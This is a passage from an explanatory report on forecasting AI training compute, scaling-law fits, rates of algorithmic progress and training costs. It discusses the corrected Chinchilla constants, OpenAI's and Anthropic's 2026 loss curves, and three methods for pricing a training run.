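The published exponent for model size was also suspiciously precise, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The refit gives an interval about 50 times wider.

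One of the original study's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. It also stopped early in the repeated fits that were supposed to measure uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely precise. The paper's main text also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset.

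These mistakes matter more at larger scales. For the run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the original constants, even unrounded, predict a loss of 1.80, while the corrected ones predict 1.88. Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute could reach 1.80, because it is below the floor. But the floor has a standard error of 0.03, about half the 0.063 gap between it and the corrected prediction. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues find that the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale, or a model of 0.6 to 2 trillion parameters.

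The refitted exponent of 0.51 still supports the finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. But this case shows that a mistake in the fitting program can lead to a bad forecast even when a controlled experiment produces good data.

### How far a fit can go

Such problems are hard to detect in most studies because researchers report too little. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 provided analysis code, and 23 did not describe how they had fitted their curves. Most did not meaningfully test the fitted law. Only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and the field had not agreed how far beyond the data a law remains accurate.

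Li and colleagues also refitted three datasets while changing one decision at a time. Some choices, such as using the approximation of 6 operations per parameter per token, made no visible difference, but others changed the result. When they kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio for large runs was below 18, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it was above 22. A researcher who tests only a narrow range of ratios may therefore find the ratio they expected.

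Using a single ratio of tokens to parameters is worse still. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and the fit can't separate the effect of model size from that of data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to such data and tested them on runs with other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. Developers do change the ratio. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 70B on about 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1 405B on about 39.

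Even a broad set of runs gives only limited protection against extrapolation errors. In *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's formula fits one set of runs with an R² of 0.995, but its errors on the most distant runs are about three times its errors within the range of the data. On another set, with an R² of 0.992, the ratio is more than six. *Skaling* also proposes a different formula, which roughly halves the error within the range on the first set but hardly changes the error on the most distant runs.

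Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, ran a similar test on Hoffmann's own data. Hoffmann's formula described the whole dataset well. But when they fitted it only to low-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest of these, its predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened as the gap in compute grew. Their alternative treats training as a series of noisy steps towards the bottom of a simple curved surface, which lets it account for batch size as well as model size and data. It predicted losses better than Hoffmann's formula across compute gaps of up to 1,000-fold. However, their largest runs took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one eight-millionth of Grok 4's compute, so the result is only weak evidence about frontier models.

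Small models are also hard to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a reliable law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries too few combinations will make the small models look worse than they are and fit the wrong scaling law, much as Kaplan did.

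With enough tuning, the law extrapolated successfully across about one order of magnitude in model size. Lourie and colleagues found that beyond that range, separate samples of runs gave widely different predictions because each gave a different value for E. An error in E has little effect on predictions near the data, where the other constants compensate for it, but farther away the other terms shrink and the prediction depends mostly on E.

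Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two language model designs that differ in where they place a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range. The design that did worse in the experiments appeared to do better at large scale when they assumed each design had its own E, but stayed worse at every scale when they assumed both had the same E. They could not tell from the runs which assumption was right, so they preferred the design that did better near the scales they had tested and was easier to tune.

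### From loss to performance on tasks

The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Nobody could tell from those two losses that Gopher would score 60.0 per cent on MMLU and Chinchilla 67.6. To forecast what models can do, a forecaster also needs the relationship between loss and task performance, which is much less regular.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict or showed no trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on the C4 dataset when loss was measured on web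 text, but more slowly when it was measured on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one controlled study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

These results are for individual tasks at modest scales, and an average over many tasks may be smoother. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better measurement methods may also help.

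Loss is a better guide to accuracy when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) plotted accuracy against loss for both of their designs on several easy tasks, and all the models fell on a common trend. They cite earlier work that found the same across changes in model size and design. Loss can therefore help a developer choose between two designs trained on the same text. It is much less useful for comparing models from different companies, whose training data differs and is often secret.

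Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that a model's loss on ordinary web text can be a poor guide to its performance on difficult tests. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by this loss and compared the ranking with the models' scores on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

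The researchers' alternative uses worked solutions to the test problems. The model reads a solution written by a stronger model, and at each token the researchers record how well it predicted the next one and how confident it was. They combine 80 of these measurements into one score, using results from other tests to help choose the weights. This raised the correlation to 0.81. In a separate experiment, they used a similar measurement to forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers that range in less than two years. The method also needs access to the model's predicted probabilities, so it can't be applied to a model whose training hasn't started.

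### Forecasting the rest of a run

Language models are now an alternative to curve fitting. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, gave various forecasters the first 20 per cent of each curve and asked them to predict the rest. The language models also received a description of the run, its settings and parts of its code. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last known value, and 1 means it was perfect.

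| Type of run | Best curve fitter | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pre-training and fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.13 | 0.43 |

On loss curves, the best curve fitter's typical error was 38 per cent of the error from repeating the last value, and the best language model's, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was 34 per cent. The smooth beginning of a loss curve already contains most of the information needed to predict the rest. Giving a language model the results of related runs helped much more than replacing the curve fitter with a language model, reducing the model's error on loss curves by 39 per cent.

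In reinforcement learning, where the curve shows how well the model's attempts score, curve fitting was barely better than assuming no change. About a third of the best language model's advantage there came from reading the description and code. Curve fitting's weakness here matters for compute forecasts because developers now use reinforcement learning in training reasoning models, and neither Kaplan's nor Hoffmann's study covers it. All the forecasters did much worse on sparsely recorded runs that Zhao and colleagues collected from the public, and none could reliably identify runs that would fail.

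The benchmark tests how well a forecaster predicts the outcome of a training run that has already started. A forecaster that does well on this may not do well at predicting the results of a model with 100 times the compute.

### Spending and future recipes

A forecaster has to supply the compute figure that goes into a scaling law. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the largest cluster costs between $30 billion and $1 trillion. If training compute rises in proportion to spending, the corrected formula implies that the loss above E would be about 1.9 times as high in the cheapest scenario as in the most expensive one. The formula can't predict how much investors will spend.

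A scaling law also applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models that produce text by refining many words at once instead of writing them in order. As with ordinary language models, the best model size and amount of data each grew as compute to the power 0.50. But for the same compute, the best choice was a smaller model trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's results recommend, a factor nobody could have worked out from Hoffmann's 400 runs.

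Whitfill and colleagues estimate a rate of algorithmic progress that would cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 43 in three years. By comparison, following Kaplan's exponents instead of Hoffmann's across a 1,000-fold increase in compute raises the compute needed by a factor of only about two. Researchers cannot check the estimated rate of progress by studying a single recipe.

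## Deciding which evidence to trust for which question

On 16 July 2020, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, criticized Thompson and colleagues for writing a paper about scaling by "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature" instead of using existing controlled experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling study that January, so a better source was available, at least for language models.

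In the 2022 version of the paper, Thompson and colleagues reply that their study is a meta-analysis of how the whole field scales, and that it accounts for innovation better than experiments in which researchers vary the compute for their own models. They also argue that a steep curve from a controlled study may only show that the small versions of a model are bad.

A commenter later accused Branwen of not having read the paper, because it does discuss earlier scaling studies. Branwen replied that he had criticised the 2020 version, two years before the revision came out. He was not impressed by the additions, though he granted that Thompson and colleagues now acknowledged the earlier research and tried to defend their approach. He didn't explain what was wrong with the defence, but two of their examples can be used to partly test it.

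### Scaling up and scaling down

Suppose a team designs an image classifier for a large size, where its error is 10 per cent, then trains a shrunken version with a hundredth of the compute to draw a scaling curve. If the true compute exponent is 12, a model designed for the smaller size would have an error of 14.7 per cent. The shrunken version's error is 20 per cent because its proportions and settings don't suit its size. A power law through the team's two results has an exponent of 6.6 and predicts an error of 5 per cent for a model with 100 times the compute of the large one. A well-designed model with that much compute would have an error of 6.8 per cent.

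A team that enlarges a good small design runs the opposite risk. If it tunes the large versions badly, the curve will be too flat and the forecast too pessimistic.

Thompson and colleagues' examples are NASNet and EfficientNet, two families of image classifiers that Google released in several sizes. NASNet has an exponent of 5.3, so halving its error takes about 39 times the compute. Extrapolating its curve gives an error more than two percentage points lower than that of the best real model. If that were right, researchers could have set a record by enlarging a 2017 design without using anything invented since. Nobody seems to have done this, which is some evidence that the curve is too steep.

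EfficientNet has an exponent of 12.3, which means that halving its error takes about 5,000 times the compute. The ImageNet regression for the whole field has an exponent of 12.2 (given earlier as 12.1 because of rounding). EfficientNet's designers started with a small network and enlarged it by a fixed rule that increases depth, width and image resolution together, so its small versions were not cut-down copies of a large one. In this case, the controlled curve and the scattered papers give almost the same forecast.

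That agreement seems to conflict with the claim that controlled studies miss innovation. The field's newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the field should appear to need less extra compute per halving than a family with a fixed recipe. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their regression to separate out the effect of better algorithms, the exponent rose to 15.5. EfficientNet's exponent should have been close to that. Perhaps its smallest versions are still a little weak for their size, or perhaps errors in the published compute figures pushed the 15.5 too high, but one family isn't enough to tell.

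The examples don't show that Branwen was right either. A forecaster who followed his advice and picked NASNet would estimate that each halving takes less than a hundredth of the compute that EfficientNet implies. A controlled curve is only as reliable as the tuning at each size, as Kaplan and colleagues' badly trained small models also showed.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Branwen's objection doesn't apply to forecasts of how much compute developers will use. Experiments can't show how much a company will decide to spend. These forecasts need only release dates and compute figures, so mixed recipes don't make them less reliable, though missing figures do.

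A developer planning its next run with a known recipe should use its own small runs to forecast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A table of other people's results would add differences in data, tuning and reporting that are unrelated to the planned run.

Training recipes change over several years, and Thompson and colleagues are right that a curve fitted to a fixed recipe leaves this out. But the compute slope in their main regression also includes the effect of innovation, so it is safer to take the exponent from a well-tuned family of models and estimate algorithmic progress separately.

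With EfficientNet's exponent, cutting the ImageNet error from 9 to 5 per cent takes about 1,400 times the compute. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.2 a year, the rate in Thompson and colleagues' regression, reaching 5 per cent six years later takes only 12 times the compute of the 9 per cent model. If they improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues use for AI agents, it takes less compute than the 9 per cent model did. The assumed rate of progress therefore matters at least as much as the exponent.

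Any error in the compute estimate carries over into a cost forecast. The forecast's other main input is the price of computation, which comes from the market, and scaling experiments don't measure it.

### A separate line for each model family

Published results become more useful when the forecaster keeps track of which models share a recipe. Take two invented families with these test scores:

| Family | Training compute | Score |
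|---|---|---|
| Older | 10²² FLOP | 40 |
| Older | 10²³ FLOP | 50 |
| Newer | 10²⁴ FLOP | 75 |
| Newer | 10²⁵ FLOP | 85 |

Within each family, ten times the compute adds 10 points. A single line fitted through all four models has a slope of 16 because it mixes the effect of compute with that of the newer family's better recipe. Fitting a separate starting level for each family gives a slope of 10 and a 15-point advantage for the newer family at equal compute. That advantage equals the gain from using 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute.

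Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed this idea for language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered benchmark results for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying measures of capability account for most of the differences in scores. Within a family *f*, each measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

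capability = a_f + b_f × log(compute)

The constants a_f and b_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. An S-shaped curve then converts capability into the score on a particular test, because scores must stay between zero and 100 per cent.

This answers part of Branwen's objection, since the slope comes from comparing models that one developer trained in similar ways. Closed models are also of some use, because the step from underlying capability to a difficult test doesn't involve compute. A model with published scores can help to fit that step even if nobody knows how much compute it used. Ruan and colleagues found that results on simple benchmarks could predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

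Nobody knows the constants for a model family that doesn't exist yet, so a forecast for 2030 has to assume how much more efficient new families will be, and past differences between families are the only guide. Many developers also release too few sizes to estimate a slope precisely. Models in the same family can differ in more than size, for instance when the developer trains the largest one on relatively little data.

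A forecaster can at least check whether different families have similar slopes. Whitfill and colleagues did so in November 2025 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that a single slope described both well. That supports their assumption about how compute affects time horizon when the recipe stays the same, but it doesn't test the other half of their model, which is how fast recipes improve.

### How fast algorithms improve

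*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that rate from more than 200 published language-model results from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each parameter and each training token becomes more valuable every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

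In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of these gains. They estimated that Ho and colleagues' work implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to measure what it contributes. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and others that they assessed from the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

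Most of the missing progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with different amounts of compute. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage was modest in small models and very large in big ones. Including this effect brought the explained total to 6,930-fold, about a third of the original estimate. Neil Thompson co-authored both studies, so by 2025 he was using controlled experiments to check estimates made from scattered results.

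A small difference in exponents is enough to produce such an effect. If the loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −*a* with the old design and −*b* with the new one, and the floor is the same, then

compute saved by the new design ∝ compute^(b/a − 1)

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a mixture-of-experts design that is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Under the formula, *b* would need to be only about 11 per cent larger than *a*. A researcher who ran an ablation at 10²⁰ FLOP would find a 10 per cent gain and might dismiss the design.

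Gundlach and colleagues got their large figure by extrapolating the two scaling curves well beyond the experiments. If the larger LSTMs or the smaller Transformers were badly tuned, the gap between the exponents would be wrong, and the resulting error in the figure would grow with each tenfold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues had raised the same problem with NASNet.

Training data is another possible source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took an open model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the latest was much larger and had been filtered for quality by a trained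 classifier. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text, so Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests.

Better data was equivalent to 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes to 3.7 times. The two improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44 times over six years. An ablation study that changes only the model would miss most of that gain.

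| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' published results, as totalled by Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without scale effects | 2012–2023 | under 100× | under 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with scale effects | 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 2.2× |
| Patel and Han, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 44× | 1.9× |

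The rates cover different years and measure performance differently, so they needn't agree exactly, but scale still seems to explain much of the spread. Patel and Han used 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. They argue that many model improvements mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory. Their experiments can't detect that benefit. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Their 12.0 for data may therefore be too high for frontier models, and their 3.7 for recipes too low.

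Regressions on published results can't easily separate gains that came with time from gains that appeared only because compute grew, since new algorithms and larger training runs arrived together. This does little harm to a forecast that assumes compute will keep growing at the same pace, but if the forecast assumes slower growth, the historical rate of improvement is probably too high.

Davidson shows how a company could measure the difference. In another made-up example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. The company then retrains the 2026 design with only 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times. Over five years, the two rates would compound to gains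 of about 410 and 98 times. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would make the bias in their figures small, but he wants them to publish the data.

### OpenAI's loss series

All these estimates compare models that different people trained and tested. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of a series of base models that OpenAI had trained and tested itself. Base models have been pre-trained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon tests, analysed 13 of the models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

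The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in scaling laws. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the data.

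Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the loss trend with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token had therefore been rising by about 2 per cent a year and is now rising by about 17 per cent. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. METR has since estimated that the decline became four to ten times as fast, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish technology news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

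Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about a quarter each time compute grows fivefold. That part is 0.157 for Chinchilla, so if compute grew fivefold every year, the loss would fall by 0.039 in the first year, 0.029 in the second and 0.022 in the third. The constants for OpenAI's code will be different, but under any power law with a floor, the reductions shrink over time when compute grows at a steady rate.

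For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, the logarithm of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has to grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing by a factor of 5 a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 5⁷, or about 78,000, which is hardly believable. If it had been growing by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a factor of 17 would be enough. The plausibility of the explanation therefore depends heavily on how fast OpenAI's effective compute was growing before 2026, which we can't tell from the loss figures alone.

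### Possible measurement problems

Using one dataset removes most doubts about comparability, but a few remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that the series doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11 per cent even though the model predicts the code equally well. A loss of 0.5, for example, would rise by about 0.056, cancelling two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the trend before the break look too flat.

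OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

The data also consist entirely of code. If OpenAI put more code into its training mix in 2026, the loss on this dataset would fall faster than the loss on ordinary text. The model would really be better at predicting code, but the faster fall would be a poor basis for forecasting anything else.

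### Catching up or speeding up

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then did a lot of delayed work at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for one or more large training runs if each takes three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pre-training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

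The series fits this account quite well. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that the new improvement began with GPT-5.3. By his reading, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same. If so, some of the 2026 fall in loss only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached in early 2025 with a much larger model.

Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up AI research by writing code, running experiments or finding better training methods. OpenAI's agents were doing a growing share of such work in 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI's help. This explanation and the catch-up could both be partly true, since AI could have helped OpenAI work through the backlog.

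The two explanations imply different futures, though. On METR's fitted lines, the loss fell by roughly 0.12 between February and November 2026, more than in the three or so years before. The average over the whole series is a fall of about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should flatten towards roughly that average once the backlog is gone, whereas if AI is speeding up research, it could stay steep or get steeper. The newest internal model has a lower loss again, but one more point can't show which explanation is right, because a backlog can last for more than one model.

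### Anthropic's curve and the capability indices

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the companies use different data and units. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

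That supports the catch-up explanation for at least part of OpenAI's sevenfold change, since a company that hadn't stalled had less to catch up on. But OpenAI's backlog can't explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster, so any real change at Anthropic must have another cause, such as bigger runs, better data or help from AI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index are broader measures of capability that each combine results from many tests, and neither has a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. That skill can improve test results while the base model hardly changes. Techkoll reports that the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

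There is good evidence that models with similar pre-training loss can differ in capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on that later stage. He still considers it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A forecaster can use a loss series for that purpose but needs other evidence to predict how well the finished product will perform.

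The indices also make it hard to tell what caused a change. Progress on most capability measures sped up in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. But developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same few months, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* can't cleanly attribute the speed-up to any one of these changes. One of its four measures, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

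Combining companies' results can also hide the cause of a speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the Epoch index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025 by about the same amount, roughly doubling the slope. On that reading, each company sped up once, possibly when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. People who look only at the best model from any company could mistake the second speed-up for something new and credit it to AI coding agents. The evidence for Anthropic is sparse and noisy, so this reading is plausible but not established.

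### The data that could separate the causes

METR's analysis also discusses what further data would help explain the break. Training compute is an obvious gap. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP instead of release date. If the models since February lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie well below it, the training recipe improved or the training data came to resemble the test data more closely. Losses on several kinds of text would help distinguish those last two explanations.

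Even that plot couldn't separate the effects of compute and recipe if both changed with every model. OpenAI could separate them by retraining the GPT-5.2 recipe with more compute and the GPT-6.2 recipe with less, and measuring all the results on the same held-out data. Smaller versions would be cheaper, but a gain that depends on scale might not appear in them. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they have neither the recipes nor the data. If the experiment showed that most of the improvement came from the recipe, OpenAI would still need its research records to determine how much of the new recipe came from two years of human work and how much from AI.

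## Converting compute into cost and checking for limits

A forecaster can convert a forecast from FLOP to dollars by multiplying it by the price per FLOP. The forecaster should also check whether anyone could supply the chips, electricity and money that the forecast would require.

### Three ways to price a training run

The simplest method uses the price that cloud companies charge to rent a chip:

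cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a close relative of this chip. At $2, the run costs $140 million. Each dollar then buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about seven times as much as Thompson and colleagues assumed in their projections. The cost of the run would range from $84 million, at 50 per cent utilisation and the lowest price, to $281 million, at 30 per cent utilisation and the highest price.

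Developers that own their chips, or rent them under private long-term contracts, usually pay less than the public rental price. Ben Cottier and colleagues therefore prefer a second method in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They estimate what the chips, servers and networking cost to buy, then charge the run only for the value this hardware loses during training, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips come out. If a cluster cost $800 million and its chips came out two years before training began, it is worth about $420 million when the run starts. It loses another 8 per cent over a three-month run, so the run's share of the hardware cost is about $33 million.

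Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost only $40 million, including energy. The purchase price is the relevant figure for judging who can afford to enter the market, and the cost of the run for judging what a model costs to make. The ratio between the two varies. A nine-month run on new chips would use up about a fifth of their value, so the $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's middle scenario for 2030 would add about $43 billion to the cost of such a run.

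Google's chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. For the fourth generation, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 per chip and an equivalent Nvidia price of about $12,100, and took the geometric mean, about $5,200. This is one reason Google's Gemini Ultra has an estimated cost of $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Gemini Ultra took more compute. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia-style chips and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. The cloud method gives costs about twice as high on average.

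The third method covers the whole development of a model. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They then counted the contributors listed for each model, guessed what share of their time each gave to it, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year. They did this for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, hardware 47 to 65 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Leaving out company shares given to employees reduces the staff portion to between 19 and 33 per cent. The 49 per cent figure is for Gemini Ultra and may be too high, because many of the 941 contributors Google listed probably did very little work on the model.

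### Costs growing 2.4 or 3.5 times a year

Cottier and colleagues fitted cost trends to models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023 that were in the top 10 by training compute at release.

| Cost measured | Models | Growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up, plus energy | 45 | 2.4× | 2.0–3.1× |
| The same, without TPU-trained models | 23 | 2.9× | 2.3–3.8× |
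| Cloud rental | 40 | 2.6× | 2.1–3.2× |
| Buying all the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.0–3.0× |

Training GPT-4 cost $40 million, so costs have to rise 25-fold to reach $1 billion. At 2.4 times a year, that takes 3.7 years, which is why Cottier and colleagues forecast training runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5 times a year. At that rate, costs would have reached $1 billion in about October 2025, only 2.6 years after GPT-4's release.

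Epoch AI's summary gives no method or interval for the 3.5, so the difference can only be explained roughly. Part of it is that compute has grown faster in the newer sample. Training compute for frontier models of all kinds grew about 4.2 times a year from 2018, compared with 5 times for language models since 2020, a ratio of 1.19. TPUs may account for much of the rest, since leaving them out raises Cottier and colleagues' rate by a factor of 1.21. The product of these two ratios is 1.44, close to the 1.46 ratio of 3.5 to 2.4. With figures this rough, such a close match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that the two estimates don't conflict.

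The earlier check divided compute growth of 5x by growth of 1.49x in chip performance per dollar, which gave cost growth of 3.4x. Using the interval of 4x to 6x for compute growth gives cost growth of 2.7x to 4.0x. The 1.49x is an average over an uneven period. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a year with no improvement, fivefold growth in compute would mean fivefold growth in cost.

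Another check uses chip-hours. In Epoch AI's split of compute growth since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year and the length of runs by 1.53, so chip-hours grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. Cloud cost grew at the same rate, which implies that the rental price of a chip-hour stayed about level, even as each chip got faster by a factor of 1.41 a year. If both trends continued, fivefold annual growth in compute would require 3.5 times as many chip-hours each year (5 ÷ 1.41), and cost would grow by the same factor.

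Rental prices can also rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that they had risen by around 30 per cent by May that year because demand exceeded supply. A forecaster can use the long-run improvement in chips to forecast costs five years ahead, but should use current contracts to forecast next year's costs.

### Extending a trend until it becomes absurd

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University extended this trend until a single training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year, and concluded that the trend could not last.

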